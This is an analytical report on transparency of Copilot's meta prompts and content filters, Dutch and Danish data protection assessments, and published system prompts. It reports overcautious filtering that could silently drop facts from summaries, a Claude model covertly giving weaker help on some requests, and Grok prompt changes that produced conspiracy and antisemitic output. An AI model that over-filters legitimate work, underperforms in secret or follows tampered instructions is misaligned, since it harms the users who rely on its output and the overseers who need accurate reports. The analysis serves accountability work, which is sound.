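The strength of the case for secrecy depends on what the vendor is withholding. The classifier and its threshold are directly useful to an attacker, but the error rate is much less so. Knowing that a filter misses 15% of harmful answers doesn't reveal which ones it misses. The commercial argument for keeping the meta prompt secret is weaker than it looks, because a competitor's model may not respond to the same wording, and Microsoft already gives its safety templates away.

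Both arguments are also about publishing the meta prompt, but an auditor could read it in confidence. According to its transparency report, Microsoft worked over the past year with ten outside firms on general AI risks and with eight firms and government institutes on severe ones such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. If it can arrange for selected outsiders to test its systems, it could presumably let a few of them read a meta prompt.

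### Who is responsible for the result

Microsoft runs all of Copilot, so it can't blame a filter supplier when the filters miss something, which a buyer may find convenient. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI for agent design*, people who build their own agents on Copilot don't configure the safety filters, because Microsoft enforces them across the platform. A vendor can argue that customers should judge it by the results and let its engineers decide how to achieve them. If a ministry insisted on a particular sentence in the meta prompt and the sentence backfired, it would be hard to say who was at fault.

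But the company that operates a system isn't always the one legally responsible for how it is used. EU data protection law requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025) is a template for public bodies that need to write one. Under the contract terms it describes, the customer is normally the controller, which decides why and how to process the data, and Microsoft is the processor, which acts on the customer's behalf. Microsoft reminds customers in the template that they remain responsible for meeting all the legal requirements of the assessment and of their use of Copilot. Microsoft also makes them responsible, in its *Artificial Intelligence overview*, for ensuring that people review Copilot's output and use it appropriately.

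A ministry therefore has to account for risks that depend partly on protections it can't see. The template recommends reviewing the assessment when the processing changes substantially, for example because of new features, and it directs customers to Microsoft's product roadmap and Message Center for news of important changes. The examples don't include a rewritten meta prompt, although one could affect what Copilot writes about a citizen. The argument that a single party is responsible works for repairs, which only Microsoft can make, but much less well for accountability, because the customer has to defend its decision to use the product.

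Vendors can offer certification as a partial substitute for the details they withhold. Microsoft holds a certificate for Copilot under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI systems. Independent auditors check whether the organisation has an AI policy, makes named people responsible for it, assesses risks and effects on the public, monitors its systems and corrects problems. For a meta prompt, they could ask who is allowed to change the text, who approved the latest version and which tests it had to pass.

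Such questions are worth asking, since many failures begin with a hurried change that nobody checked. But the standard covers management, and doesn't set a maximum rate of harmful answers, the wording of a meta prompt or the sensitivity of a filter. Two companies could follow equally good procedures and hold the same certificate, yet sell assistants that differ widely in safety. A customer can't learn from the certificate how often Copilot gives a harmful answer, or which component prevents the most harmful answers.

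### How the two components differ

The meta prompt and the content filter have the same purpose but differ in most other respects, which weakens the case for judging them together.

| | Meta prompt | Content filter |
|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | In the model's input, while the model writes the answer | On the user's message before the model sees it, and on the answer afterwards |
| Shape or block | Can change the content and tone or prompt a question, but can't withhold a finished answer | Can withhold an answer or divert the user to another topic, but can't improve the wording |
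| How it fails | The model ignores a rule, loses track of it or applies it too broadly | The classifier misses harmful text or flags harmless text |
| What record it leaves | No separate record for the customer, because its effect is part of the answer | Sometimes a visible block, and a flag in the customer's logs for a suspected jailbreak |
| Who can change it | Microsoft only, though customers can add instructions for their own agents | Microsoft, though administrators can let chosen users turn off one group of filters |

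An engineer can test a content filter without running the assistant, by giving it 10,000 texts that people have already labelled as harmful or harmless and counting its mistakes. The vendor can also move the filter's threshold, so the engineer can measure how many more harmless texts it blocks for each additional harmful one it catches. A meta prompt has no threshold and produces nothing until a model reads it. The vendor's claim that a component can't be judged on its own is therefore largely true of the meta prompt, which has to be tested together with a model, but it is a poor reason not to report how well the filter works.

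Microsoft tests the parts of its own systems separately to find out what they do. The transparency report describes how it tested MAI-Image-1, an image generator. The team first tested the raw model without external guardrails and confirmed that adversarial prompts could produce some harmful images. It then turned on the text and image filters, checked what still got through, and added detectors for the gaps. Next, it ran a public benchmark. Finally, the team found that innocent requests such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce images of children nobody had asked for. It made the system more sensitive to this and accepted that some harmless images would be blocked.

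If the team had tested only the finished product, it could have counted the bad images but not how many the raw model produced, and it would have had to guess where to add a detector. This example is a picture generator rather than Copilot, and Microsoft published no error rates for these steps. The steps also don't isolate the system message, which Microsoft adds later, when it builds the model into an application. Even so, the company evidently thinks it is worth testing with a layer missing.

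Microsoft's account of Copilot Cowork is less informative. The team ran custom evaluations for harmful output, jailbreaks and planted instructions, but Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" without giving a figure or a clear baseline. If the baseline was Cowork without the team's extra safeguards, Microsoft has already done something close to an ablation and could publish the result.

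### The switch for harmful content protection

Customers can now remove one of the layers themselves. Microsoft (2025) made a control called harmful content protection generally available for Copilot Chat that September. It is meant for people such as police investigators, who may need a summary of violent messages, and content moderators, who may have to sort through hate speech.

An administrator selects a group of users, each of whom can then turn the protection off for a single conversation. They can't turn it back on in that conversation, but it is on by default in each new one. According to Microsoft's guide for users, the protection filters out sexual material, violence, hate speech, fairness concerns and self-harm. According to its guide for administrators, nobody can disable the prompt injection defences, copyright safeguards, biosecurity protections or image protections. The guides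 differ on agents. In the administrators' version, the default filters stay on for all agents, while in the users' version the switch also covers Microsoft's agents. Microsoft may have widened the setting and updated only one of the guides.

The switch shows that these protections can be separated in practice, since Microsoft is willing to run Copilot for certain customers with one layer missing and the others in place. It also means there is more than one "whole system" to evaluate. If Microsoft tested Copilot with every protection on, the results don't describe the investigator's version, which relies much more on the meta prompt and the model's training.

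The switch also lets customers do part of an ablation. A ministry could send the same 1,000 requests with the protection on and then off. Using the invented figures from earlier, it would count 20 harmful answers with it on and 40 with it off, and could conclude that the filter had stopped 20. It still couldn't separate the meta prompt's contribution from that of the model's training, because it can't run Copilot without a meta prompt.

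Even turning off the filter may not isolate its effect. If the meta prompt tells the model to avoid violent content, the model would still refuse the investigator's requests with only the filter off. Microsoft may therefore also change the model's instructions when somebody uses the switch. Microsoft describes what users will notice but not what changes in the system, so the ministry might be removing the filter and changing the meta prompt at the same time without knowing it.

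Microsoft's terms may also restrict outside testing. As an example of what they forbid, Microsoft says that customers can't intentionally circumvent safety filters or attempt to manipulate metaprompts in Copilot. Using an official switch is hardly circumvention, but sending the kind of adversarial prompts that Microsoft's own testers use might be, so a cautious ministry would want written permission first. A vendor that asks outsiders to judge its product by results should make clear that they are allowed to run the necessary tests.

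Microsoft could fairly reply that a component doesn't have a value of its own just because it can be switched off. In the invented example, the meta prompt prevents 160 harmful answers when there is no filter (200 falls to 40) but only 10 when there is one (30 falls to 20). Both figures are correct, but quoting only the first would make the meta prompt look indispensable, and quoting only the second would make it look nearly useless. Most people use Copilot with everything turned on, so the figure that matters for them is the 20 harmful answers that remain when both are in place.

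This is a good reason not to rely on a single score for a component, but a buyer can still use all four figures together to see what would happen if an attacker got past the filter or an administrator turned it off. The figure of 20 alone doesn't show this. A vendor could also publish all four without revealing any of its meta prompt or the threshold of its filter, so the arguments for secrecy hardly apply to them. Customers have already asked for more than the final output. In the same month that Microsoft released the switch, Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) cited missing information and the lack of options to disable or adjust the filtering among its reasons for rating two remaining risks as medium.

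## What government assessors of Microsoft 365 Copilot asked for and obtained

The missing information behind those medium ratings had been in dispute since 2024, when the Dutch government was deciding whether its staff could use Microsoft 365 Copilot. Its assessors argued on legal grounds that a customer organisation can't accept a safeguard it can't assess.

A ministry that uses Copilot to summarise a citizen's file has a legal duty, as the controller, to keep the personal data accurate. A summary can mislead because the model invented something or because a safety mechanism kept something out. If Microsoft doesn't explain when its mechanisms take effect, the ministry can't estimate how often they make a summary misleading.

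### Who tested Copilot, and how

SLM Rijk, the ministry unit to which Microsoft addressed its letter, manages central government's dealings with Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. SURF is the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research. The consultancy Privacy Company carried out the DPIA for SLM, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Privacy risks to Microsoft Copilot mapped out* (2025), and worked with SURF on a version for education. The assessors examined the paid product, which can search an organisation's emails, documents and meeting notes. The education version covers only employees and adult students, because Microsoft doesn't offer the paid licence for minors.

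The assessors combined several methods, some of which came much closer than others to examining the meta prompt and the filters. For the 2025 update, Privacy Company intercepted the network traffic between its test devices and Microsoft, on Windows, on macOS and in a browser. PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* reports that this revealed 208 types of telemetry event, the small automatic reports that software sends about its own use. This is strong evidence because it doesn't depend on Microsoft's word. But interception captures only what travels between the device and Microsoft. Copilot is a cloud service, so it presumably adds the meta prompt and runs the filters on Microsoft's servers, where the testers couldn't observe them.

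EU law gives people the right to request the data an organisation holds about them. *IBD Notitie m.b.t. DPIA MS Copilot*, from the Dutch municipalities' security service (Informatiebeveiligingsdienst), reports that Microsoft's replies to such requests were incomplete and hard to understand, and that organisations had to buy an expensive licence to get at the data easily. Microsoft later explained that some fields were empty because it collects no data for them. Even a perfect reply would probably not include the meta prompt, because it isn't data about the person asking.

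Trial prompts come closer to evaluating the meta prompts, since every answer has been through the whole system. In one trial, Copilot answered a question about international data transfers by suggesting five recent scientific papers with different titles. All five linked to the same source, one of ten articles the testers had stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's document system. Testers can easily spot an invented paper by following the link, but it is much harder to notice a sentence that Copilot left out for safety reasons.

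For the rest, the assessors depended on Microsoft's answers to their questions. SLM Rijk writes in a 2024 memo to government IT managers, *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA*, that it contacted Microsoft repeatedly, invited the company to propose measures and suggested some itself.

### Four high risks in December 2024

SLM published the public version of the DPIA on 17 December 2024, with four high and six low risks. Computable reported that SURF's version ran to 213 pages and had the same number of high risks but seven groups of smaller ones. Under EU law, an organisation that can't reduce a high risk has to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data.

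Three of the high risks concerned the data Microsoft collects about Copilot use. Employees couldn't view it properly, organisations didn't know exactly what it contained, and nobody outside Microsoft knew how long the company kept it. Formally, Microsoft could keep it for as long as the user remained a customer plus 180 days, which the Informatiebeveiligingsdienst points out could exceed ten years for a long-serving municipal employee. The fourth risk was that Copilot would generate inaccurate or incomplete personal data, harming the people concerned.

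This fourth risk includes the complaint about safety mechanisms. According to the Informatiebeveiligingsdienst's summary, Microsoft was not transparent enough about how its Responsible AI filtering takes European human rights into account, or about whether it over-filters subjects that may be controversial elsewhere in the world. The recommended measure was not to use Copilot until Microsoft had become more open about how it applies the filter.

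The privacy assessment raises human rights under a heading about accuracy, and an invented example shows how the two could be connected. A municipal officer asks Copilot to summarise the file of a woman who needs emergency housing because her husband beat her after learning of her relationship with another woman. A filter for violence or sexual content might block the request, in which case the officer would notice and read the file. A model following an overcautious instruction might instead produce a smooth summary that mentions "family problems". Every sentence would be true, but the summary would leave out why her need is urgent, and the officer might never find out. The assessment's complaint is about what Microsoft hadn't shown, and is not a finding that Copilot suppresses such subjects.

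Microsoft has published little since then that would settle the matter. Microsoft (2026), for example, tells its own employees that Copilot rejects prompts that break laws or policies, but not which country's laws it means. The Dutch assessors similarly complained that Microsoft claimed Copilot's answers were becoming more reliable but didn't let customers see the measurements.

Microsoft's main reply on accuracy, which de Ranitz gives in *Microsoft Update*, is that responsibility is shared. Customers have to teach their staff that Copilot predicts text and must not replace their own decisions. This is a reasonable answer to the invented papers, because a careful user can check a reference, but it works less well for omissions. The officer would have to read the whole file to discover that a summary lacks something, which leaves little point in asking for one. The assessors also doubted that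 users would stay careful. They thought the chat format encouraged misplaced trust despite the warning Microsoft puts under every answer, and they wanted more "friction", or design features that make people stop and check.

SLM concluded that organisations could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the law. It still allowed existing pilots to continue if they stayed manageable, which could mean adequate internal supervision, no full rollout, no uses that the EU's AI Act bans or classes as high-risk, and no use case aimed at processing personal data. The Informatiebeveiligingsdienst softened the advice further for municipalities by adding the words "for processing personal data" where the DPIA recommended not using Copilot. It reasoned that writing a short text for residents about an event carries little or no risk. Amsterdam nevertheless decided not to start a pilot it had proposed.

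In practice, the assessors made exceptions to their principle. They accepted a safeguard they couldn't assess if its failure would do little harm to anyone, but objected to it if Copilot would be writing about people.

### The fundamental rights assessment that SLM stopped

SLM originally planned to address the human rights question in a separate study, a Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), which it began alongside the DPIA. The FRAIA is a Dutch method for judging how an algorithm affects rights other than privacy. The AI Act didn't require one for Copilot, but SLM wanted experience with the method because it thought government should be careful with AI.

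The assessment stopped before it was finished. In its memo, SLM Rijk says the method turned out to be less suitable for a general-purpose AI system, whose nature and complexity call for additional ways of evaluating it. SLM Rijk doesn't blame Microsoft's secrecy. Such an assessment is easiest when an algorithm has one job, such as selecting benefit claims for a fraud check, because the assessor can then ask who is affected and what happens to a person the algorithm wrongly selects. Copilot may draft a speech or summarise a disciplinary file, so those questions have no single answer.

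SLM described the halt as temporary and planned to look for other methods and seek guidance from the European Commission's AI Office and the national regulator, but it gave no date for resuming. Meanwhile, the question about European human rights remained in a document about personal data, where it could count only as one element of one risk. Full access to Microsoft's meta prompt would not have enabled the assessors to complete the FRAIA, because they would still have lacked an agreed way to judge the prompt's effect on, say, freedom of expression across thousands of different uses.

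### What Microsoft promised

Belghmidi reproduces Microsoft's letter to SLM from Aleš Holeček, the chief technology officer of its Experiences and Devices division. The letter apparently dates from 16 December 2024, the date in the file name of Microsoft's follow-up. Microsoft set 4 April 2025 as the deadline for every commitment, but the commitments differ greatly in strength. On diagnostic data, Microsoft promises to "implement" a policy of keeping personal data for no more than eighteen months, with exceptions for security and legal purposes. On its responsible AI mechanisms, it promises to discuss an approach to an industry-wide standard and to "investigate options" that would help customers assess how the mechanisms affect personal data. Asked for specific accuracy figures, it offers "insights" into the privacy principle within its responsible AI practices.

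A meeting would have been enough to fulfil each of Microsoft's promises about responsible AI. Two days after the apparent date of Microsoft's letter, SLM told government organisations in a memo that Microsoft had made no concrete commitments yet. SLM may have drafted the memo before the letter arrived, but the letter's wording would support the same conclusion. Microsoft wrote that it understood SLM would amend the DPIA to reflect that the concerns had been addressed. SLM planned to agree on measures first, evaluate them and then reassess.

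In an April 2025 post, de Ranitz wrote that Microsoft believed it had addressed all four concerns before the deadline and was confident this would allow the high ratings to be reconsidered. On accuracy, the post cites Microsoft's new ISO 42001 certificate, which covers management rather than error rates.

SURF and Privacy Company published their update in September. They no longer rated any risk as high, and rated two as medium and nine as low. The medium risks were inaccurate or incomplete personal data in Copilot's answers and Microsoft's eighteen-month retention of pseudonymised usage data. SURF dropped its advice against Copilot and recommended restraint instead. The low ratings hold only if an institution takes the recommended measures, which include blocking access to the Bing search engine and monitoring the quality of work made with Copilot.

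Privacy Company says the ratings are medium because Microsoft's measures "are not yet enough, or cannot yet be verified". Even a good measure doesn't lower the rating until someone independent can check it. For example, Microsoft had promised to add friction to the interface, but the details were confidential and it hadn't introduced the changes yet.

SURF also asked institutions to send it copies of all complaints about inaccurate personal data, including complaints about incorrect filtering. This is an easy way to gather evidence that Microsoft doesn't control. It should catch visible blocks fairly well but will miss most silent omissions. Suppose that safety mechanisms distort 200 of 10,000 summaries about people. If users compare one summary in ten with the underlying documents and notice half of the distortions in those they check, they find ten. If half of those users complain, SURF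 receives five complaints, which would put the rate of distortion at 0.05% instead of the true 2%.

### The Workplace Harms filter

By the time of the update, Microsoft had also added the Workplace Harms filter, which is supposed to stop Copilot from judging employees by their workplace messages. For example, if a manager asks which team member sounds least committed in recent emails, Copilot should not name anyone.

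Microsoft says it developed the filter in dialogue with works councils, which represent employees in companies in many European countries. Its own works councils, which had a formal say in the matter, had dealt with Copilot early on. Microsoft says they adopted a position of "conditional tolerance", allowing the company to use Copilot in their countries under certain restrictions while they reviewed it. They could then ask Microsoft to block features or improve the product.

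The Dutch assessors then found that they couldn't assess the filter. In a passage of the update quoted by PPC Land, they note that Microsoft had published four sentences about the filter's purpose. Microsoft had earlier committed to documenting its definitions of workplace harms and its scale for grading their severity, in as much detail as for the Harmful Content filter. The assessors couldn't tell whether the four sentences were meant to replace that commitment.

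Microsoft's documentation of the older filter sets a fairly modest standard for disclosure. In the version that the blogger kurtsh (2025) reproduces, Microsoft names the filter's four categories of harm and says it trained and tested the classifiers for them in various languages. A customer can at least work out roughly which subjects are at risk of over-filtering.

The definition matters more for workplace harms, because the forbidden activity looks like ordinary work. A confidential counsellor may want a summary of emails in which an employee describes being bullied. A head of department may need the main points of a colleague's written feedback on a project, and a university may want help comparing a lecturer's course evaluations with last year's. All of these requests involve judgments about employees drawn from workplace communications. The works councils presumably wanted to stop some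 of them, but probably not all. An organisation can't work out from a statement of purpose which requests Microsoft meant to block, though a severity scale with examples might make that clear.

The assessors also wanted options to disable or adjust both filters, and they quickly got part of this. According to Cloudscout's *New admin policy for harmful content access in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Microsoft began rolling out its switch for harmful content in late September, for users with a Copilot licence. However, schools can't use the switch to make the filter slightly less sensitive, and Microsoft doesn't list workplace harms among the categories the switch covers.

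There may be good reasons not to let employers turn off the Workplace Harms filter. If they could, it would protect employees only from employers who chose to leave it on. Copilot's buyer and the people this filter protects have opposing interests, which is not usually true of a hate speech filter. However, Microsoft has let administrators control a similar rule. Windows Report's *IT admins will be able to block Copilot from making personal assessments* describes a policy for Teams meetings that stops Copilot from inferring emotions, making evaluations or discussing personal traits. Administrators decide whether to apply it, and users can't override them.

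Documentation doesn't raise the same difficulty. Employees and employers would both benefit from knowing what counts as a workplace harm, and a general definition would do little to help a manager get around it.

### Microsoft's account of the May 2026 reassessment

SURF had planned to reassess Copilot after six months and warned that the medium risks could become high again if Microsoft did too little. The reassessment came in May 2026. Kimmijser, writing for Microsoft, reports that SLM and SURF left their recommendation unchanged, that the four original high risks "have now been mitigated or reduced", and that the accuracy of Copilot's output and the retention of diagnostic data remain medium risks.

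These are the same two risks as in September. By Microsoft's account, eight months of work had not removed them, and the assessors had not raised them again. The headline on Microsoft's page is that deployment in the public sector "remains possible", which is compatible with the assessors' September advice but omits their advice to exercise restraint. Kimmijser's page has had the same address since 16 September 2025, but Microsoft rewrote it in May, so old links to the company's response to the September update now lead to the newer text.

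Microsoft answers both remaining points. On accuracy, it believes customers can use Copilot lawfully, provided that people review what it writes, because the product supports users and doesn't make decisions for them. On retention, it says that an eighteen-month period satisfies the legal duty to keep personal data no longer than necessary, and that diagnostic data is used to keep the service secure and working. Microsoft repeats the purpose of the Workplace Harm filter, which the DPIA mentions, and the works councils' part in it, but gives no error rate and doesn't mention the severity scale.

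In the same text, Microsoft warns of the security risks of employees bringing their own AI tools to work, and says that Copilot is the only AI product in the Netherlands to have gone through a full DPIA. This is a problem for the assessors' view, because if a ministry refuses Copilot when it can't assess the filters, some of its staff may paste the same files into a free chatbot that nobody has assessed. A strict rule against safeguards that can't be checked could therefore leave citizens worse off than a lenient one. But this argument supports using Copilot while asking Microsoft for more information, and doesn't justify withholding it.

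### The Danish assessment

Denmark took a different approach and reached a more favourable conclusion. Økonomistyrelsen's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (second version, 23 February 2026) is a 245-page DPIA by the Danish agency for public finance and the state's IT provider, Statens It, which serves around 42,000 users. The agencies conclude that authorities can use Copilot within the data protection rules, that the overall risk is low to medium once effective measures are in place, and that there is no duty to consult the data protection authority.

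The assessment covers only three uses of Copilot by civil servants. The first is general internal work, such as summarising a report. The second is an internal help desk for questions about matters such as holiday rules. The third is help with citizens' cases, including drafting letters and decisions, which is considerably more sensitive than anything SLM had in mind for its 2024 pilots. The assessment excludes fully automated decisions, profiling and direct conversations between citizens and Copilot. Each authority also has to supplement the assessment for its own purposes.

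Most of the eleven risks concern organisation and behaviour, such as unclear responsibility, staff who don't know Copilot's limits, wrong answers that lead to wrong decisions, unfair discrimination, and reviews in which a tired civil servant simply approves what the machine wrote. None is specifically about over-filtering or instructions the customer can't see, and metaprompts have no separate heading in the table of contents. The agencies seem to handle the unknown safety layer mainly by restricting what people do with Copilot and having them check the results. Økonomistyrelsen's own data protection officer lists this dependence on organisational measures as one of the central risks.

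Some of the agencies' analysis rests on what Microsoft has told the Danish state. For example, they rely on Microsoft's explanation that the data the state's software reseller receives is too aggregated to identify anyone, and they cite Microsoft's own terms. Their description of the product also includes a section on the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rules for building AI. The agencies also announce continuing audits of Microsoft's processes, which would go further than reading documents.

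The two countries' ratings are closer than their headlines suggest. The Dutch assessors listed two medium and nine low risks in September 2025, and the Danish agencies gave a combined rating of low to medium five months later. Both assume that customers take a long list of precautions. They differ mainly in how they handle missing information. The Dutch assessors responded to it with a higher risk rating and a list of demands, while the Danish agencies mostly left the authorities to deal with it.

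The tenth Danish risk is that Microsoft changes its terms or Copilot's functions in a way that harms people's rights, which would cover a rewritten meta prompt. For example, on 9 December 2026, according to Runbook Lab's *MC1546438*, Microsoft will turn on Anthropic's Claude models in Copilot by default for customers in the EU and the EFTA countries, unless an administrator opts out. McCauley and colleagues found that the same warning in a system prompt could transform one model's behaviour and leave another's almost unchanged. Assessors who were satisfied with Copilot in February or May would therefore have reason to rerun at least their trial prompts.

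### What the assessors saw, what Microsoft told them, and what is left

The table sorts the findings that bear on filters and meta prompts by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Subject | Observed by the Dutch assessors | Stated by Microsoft | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful Content filter | No option for customers to disable or adjust it before late September 2025 | It checks prompts and answers for four categories of harm | How often it blocks acceptable material about people |
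| Workplace Harms filter | Four sentences of documentation and no customer control in September 2025 | It helps prevent judgments about employees based on workplace communications | How often it blocks legitimate work, and how often it lets a judgment through |
| Meta prompt | Only its combined effect with the model and the filters, in answers to trial prompts | It helps align answers with the AI principles | Its wording, its changes and its separate effect |
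| European human rights | Too little information on how filtering takes them into account | General principles such as fairness and inclusiveness | Whether subjects that are lawful and ordinary in Europe get filtered |
| Accuracy of personal data | Errors such as invented papers | Answers are improving, and users have to check them | The results of Microsoft's own measurements |

The first column is strongest on what Microsoft had failed to document or let customers control, which an assessor can establish by reading the documentation and checking the settings. It has much less on how the safety mechanisms behave, partly because of the law the assessors were applying. A DPIA assesses whether an organisation can account for its use of personal data, so a missing explanation is already a finding, and the assessors could object to over-filtering without proving that it had harmed anyone.

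Microsoft agreed most readily to changes it could state as a rule or build as a setting, such as a retention limit, clearer access requests and a switch for harmful content. It conceded much less on evidence of how well its safety mechanisms work, even though it had offered in its letter to look into ways for customers to assess them. By applying public pressure as a large buyer, SLM and SURF obtained more than a single school could have alone, since Microsoft said its changes would benefit all its commercial customers.

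The assessors' requests were also better suited to filters than to meta prompts. A customer could learn a good deal about a classifier from definitions, a severity scale and an option to adjust the threshold, but would have to read the meta prompt itself to know exactly what the model is instructed to avoid.

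## The case for disclosing the text

The simplest way to find out what a vendor has told its model is to read the text. Unlike a model's weights, a meta prompt is short and written in ordinary language, so a works council or a journalist can read it without technical help. It also records the vendor's decisions, such as whether the assistant may criticise the company that built it. An outsider who only tests the answers might never ask the question that triggers such a rule.

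People who favour disclosure have different readers in mind. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) ask whom AI companies' disclosures are for and what decisions they might inform. A ministry that wants to summarise citizens' files with Copilot needs the meta prompt's rules on personal data and sensitive subjects, and could read them under a confidentiality agreement. A researcher needs the exact wording to run a model with and without it. A user who suspects that a chatbot's instructions protect its owner needs the text to be public, because officials may not think to look for such instructions.

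### What companies publish now

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps in August 2024 and promised to publish later changes too. Willison (2024) enjoyed reading them partly because such prompts can document things a company never thought to publish elsewhere.

The collection is less complete than it looks. Anthropic's *System prompts*, the page that introduces it, explains that for current models the collection contains one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions for other chats, including those with web search on, and its prompt updates don't apply to developers who use Claude through its programming interface (API). Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of AI developers, adds that the public text omits the model's tool descriptions. These matter for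 an agent because they usually explain what each tool does and when to use it.

A published prompt also can't reveal measures that a vendor applies elsewhere. When Anthropic first released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, the model gave deliberately weaker help with requests about building highly capable AI, and users weren't told. The system card (a developer's report on a new model), as quoted in *Behold Mythos!*, listed the methods as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Steering vectors change the model's internal state, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small part of the model. Prompt modification means that the text the model received for those requests could differ from anything on Anthropic's page. According to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026), researchers and developers accused the company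 of "secret sabotage". Willison noted that Anthropic apologised within days and said it would make the safeguards visible. The critics had learned of the practice from the system card, so in this case they learned more from a general description than they could have from the published prompt.

xAI keeps Grok's prompts in a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, lists prompts there for the chat assistant, the assistant on the social network X, and the API. They differ in ways that matter. The Grok 4 chat prompt tells the model to take a non-partisan view when a user tries to force a partisan answer, and the API prompt doesn't. The chat prompt also forbids help with cyberattacks such as ransomware, but gives no examples of where the limit lies.

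OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, which describes how the company intends its models to behave. It has more than 30 principles, with explanations, examples and exceptions, and ranks whose instructions come first. A reader can learn far more about hard cases from it than from a typical meta prompt. But as Chan points out, a model may or may not receive such a specification as input. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has published the system prompts of its products. If an OpenAI employee added a line to ChatGPT's system prompt telling it to ignore certain news sources, the Model Spec would not show the change.

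### Three changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users of X noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt that told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could find it because xAI, which Musk owns, didn't try to hide Grok's instructions. According to Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone, Musk was not involved, and xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The Decoder (2025) adds that reviewers reportedly missed the line before a larger update went live. Both accounts may be true, but the second is more awkward for xAI because it means that its review process failed.

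The next change was much more conspicuous. On 14 May 2025, Grok began replying to unrelated questions on X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory. It continued for several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The following evening, xAI said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May had directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that someone had got around its review process for prompt changes.

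xAI neither named the person nor quoted the added text in its statement. Grok offered users its own version of the instruction, but a model can easily invent such an account. The company promised stricter checks on employees' edits and, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports, a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems miss. It also put Grok's prompts on GitHub. Neowin called this a first for a frontier AI company, although Anthropic had been publishing prompts for nine months.

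The July incident involved two sets of instructions, and only one was public. PolitiFact reports that over a holiday weekend xAI added lines to Grok's public prompt telling it to assume that media viewpoints are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* describes.

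xAI apologised and blamed something else. In the statement that The Post Millennial reproduces, the company traced the behaviour to a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which had unexpectedly brought back a set of outdated instructions. They stayed live for 16 hours. One of them, as listed in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The update had also made Grok more easily influenced by existing posts on X, including extremist ones. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about not being afraid to offend doesn't appear anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. Anyone who relied on the repository would have read the weekend's additions and missed the instructions that xAI considered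 responsible.

A week later xAI explained two faults in its newer model, Grok 4. When asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI changed the prompt and published the edit, and Willison (2025) picked out a new instruction that responses "must stem from your independent analysis". Publishing the edit was useful because outsiders could compare the fault, the company's explanation and the exact remedy.

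The three incidents suggest that a sentence or two in a meta prompt can change a product's behaviour within hours, and in May the change also affected conversations about other subjects. The incidents are weaker evidence than an experiment, though, because nobody outside xAI could run Grok with and without the added lines, and in July the bot's exposure to extremist posts changed at the same time as its instructions. The July text also looks fairly harmless. A reviewer might have worried that it would make Grok rude, but would probably not have predicted praise for Hitler.

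Internal review failed differently each time. Reviewers reportedly overlooked the February edit, somebody bypassed them in May, and in July the text came in with a change to other code. Stricter approval of prompt edits could have prevented the first two failures but might easily have missed the third. Openness also has a mixed record. Users caught the February change by reading the prompt, but in May and July people noticed the assistant's answers instead.

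### An experiment with hidden descriptions of the user

Users can notice a chatbot praising Hitler without reading its prompt, but they would be much less likely to spot the effects that *Position is Power* examined in six commercial models. The researchers gave each model descriptions of the user, drawn from a set of 50 based largely on the categories that EU data protection law treats as sensitive, such as religion, health and trade union membership. They put the description either in the system prompt ("You are talking to…") or in the user's own message ("I am…"). The models then wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups, and a separate program scored how negative each text was.

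Let s(i, j) be the negativity of a model's description of group j when the user belongs to group i. For each described group, the researchers took the difference between the worst and the best treatment:

B(j) = maxᵢ s(i, j) − minᵢ s(i, j).

If a model described centrists with a negativity of 0.6 to one audience, 0.1 to another, and something in between to every other audience, B would be 0.5 for centrists. The average of B over all the groups is the bias for one way of supplying the description. The table shows the bias when the description is in the system prompt minus the bias when it is in the user's message.

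| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.127 (GPT-4o) |
| Anthropic | 0.227 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 0.335 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Google DeepMind | 0.062 (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B) | 0.197 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest difference. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, the model wrote that centrists maintain a status quo of inequality and exploitation. When it identified the user as a nationalist, the model wrote that centrists often lack courage and conviction. When users gave the same information themselves, the model gave both bland, nearly identical descriptions of centrists.

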